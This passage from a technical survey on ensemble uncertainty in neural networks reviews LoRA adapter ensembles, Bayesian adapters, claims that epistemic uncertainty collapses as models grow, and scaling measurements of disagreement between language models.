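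In an attempt to restore the lost diversity, fully trained branches were also rewarded for disagreeing. This more than doubled the spread, but higher losses for the individual members cancelled 93% to 106% of the increase. Independently trained pairs still had more spread and a lower combined loss.

Other results are more favourable to adapters. Mühlematter and colleagues, who developed LoRA ensembles for image and text classifiers, report good diversity and calibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that this work compared adapters with fine-tuned networks that also started from a shared pretrained model. Adapters may lose little compared with ordinary fine-tuning but much compared with separate pretraining, so both findings can hold.

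A single Bayesian adapter may also do better than an ensemble. In *C-LoRA* (2025), one adapter with a learned distribution over some of its weights had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble baseline on OOD questions in chemistry (1.31 versus 1.45) and physics (1.42 versus 1.58). NLL reflects accuracy as well as uncertainty, and these results come from the paper that proposed the adapter.

### Whether epistemic uncertainty collapses in large models

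Low disagreement may also have causes other than sharing. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) argues that epistemic uncertainty collapses as networks grow, even if they are trained separately. His argument starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If single networks have a variance of $v$, averages of 12 networks have a variance of only $v/12$, so two such averages nearly agree even though the individual networks do not. Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers into ensembles of this kind and found that as the groups grew, mutual information on unfamiliar images fell and OOD detection slowly got worse.

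Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network works like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten differing sub-networks from one wide network, and these recovered most of the missing mutual information. Kirsch notes that these results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, and he did not test language models.

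Two points weaken the case for a harmful collapse. First, the AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly with width, even though mutual information fell. However, Kirsch cites another group that found worse detection with larger networks on CIFAR-10. Second, Kirsch links his hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks, which he writes converge to the same function from any initialisation. That is true only if their outputs start at zero. In the earlier infinite-width example, the ensemble kept a variance of 0.79.

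Later measurements are mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty fell with size in vision transformers. In another family of image networks, it rose with size under one method and stayed roughly flat under dropout. They also fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 with a Bayesian approximation over its LoRA weights. Its uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used, so the estimate is of little use for deciding whether to collect more. They attribute this flatness to the far larger amount of pretraining data.

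Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the most direct evidence on language models, from 72 comparisons of publicly released models and their own small ones. The spread, or disagreement between separately trained models, shrank by 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters, more slowly than the error that remained after combining the members. The spread therefore makes up a growing share of the avoidable error as models get larger. For example, if it accounts for 10% of a small model's avoidable error, and a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by 29% and the remaining error by 44%, it then accounts for 12%. The size of this trend depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is at best, and some pairs differed in training data as well as random seed. The spread was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs, as one would want for unfamiliar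 inputs.

Disagreement can also vanish for a reason unrelated to size or sharing. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) considers a hidden fair coin that determines the label at one input. All the training data come from another input and carry no information about the coin, so the true epistemic uncertainty stays at $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, however much data is collected. Young proves that the ensemble's uncertainty estimate depends on how its members were trained. If they fit a single data set exactly, their variance is noise from initialisation, at a scale the experimenter sets, like the variance of $\theta_2$ under the unconstrained loss.

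If the members have instead learned from many tasks how to predict under uncertainty, each correctly gives both labels a probability of 0.5. They agree perfectly, so mutual information is zero. Young's result covers models trained to learn from examples in their input, which large language models can also do to some degree. For such models, low mutual information may mean that every member is uncertain in the same way.
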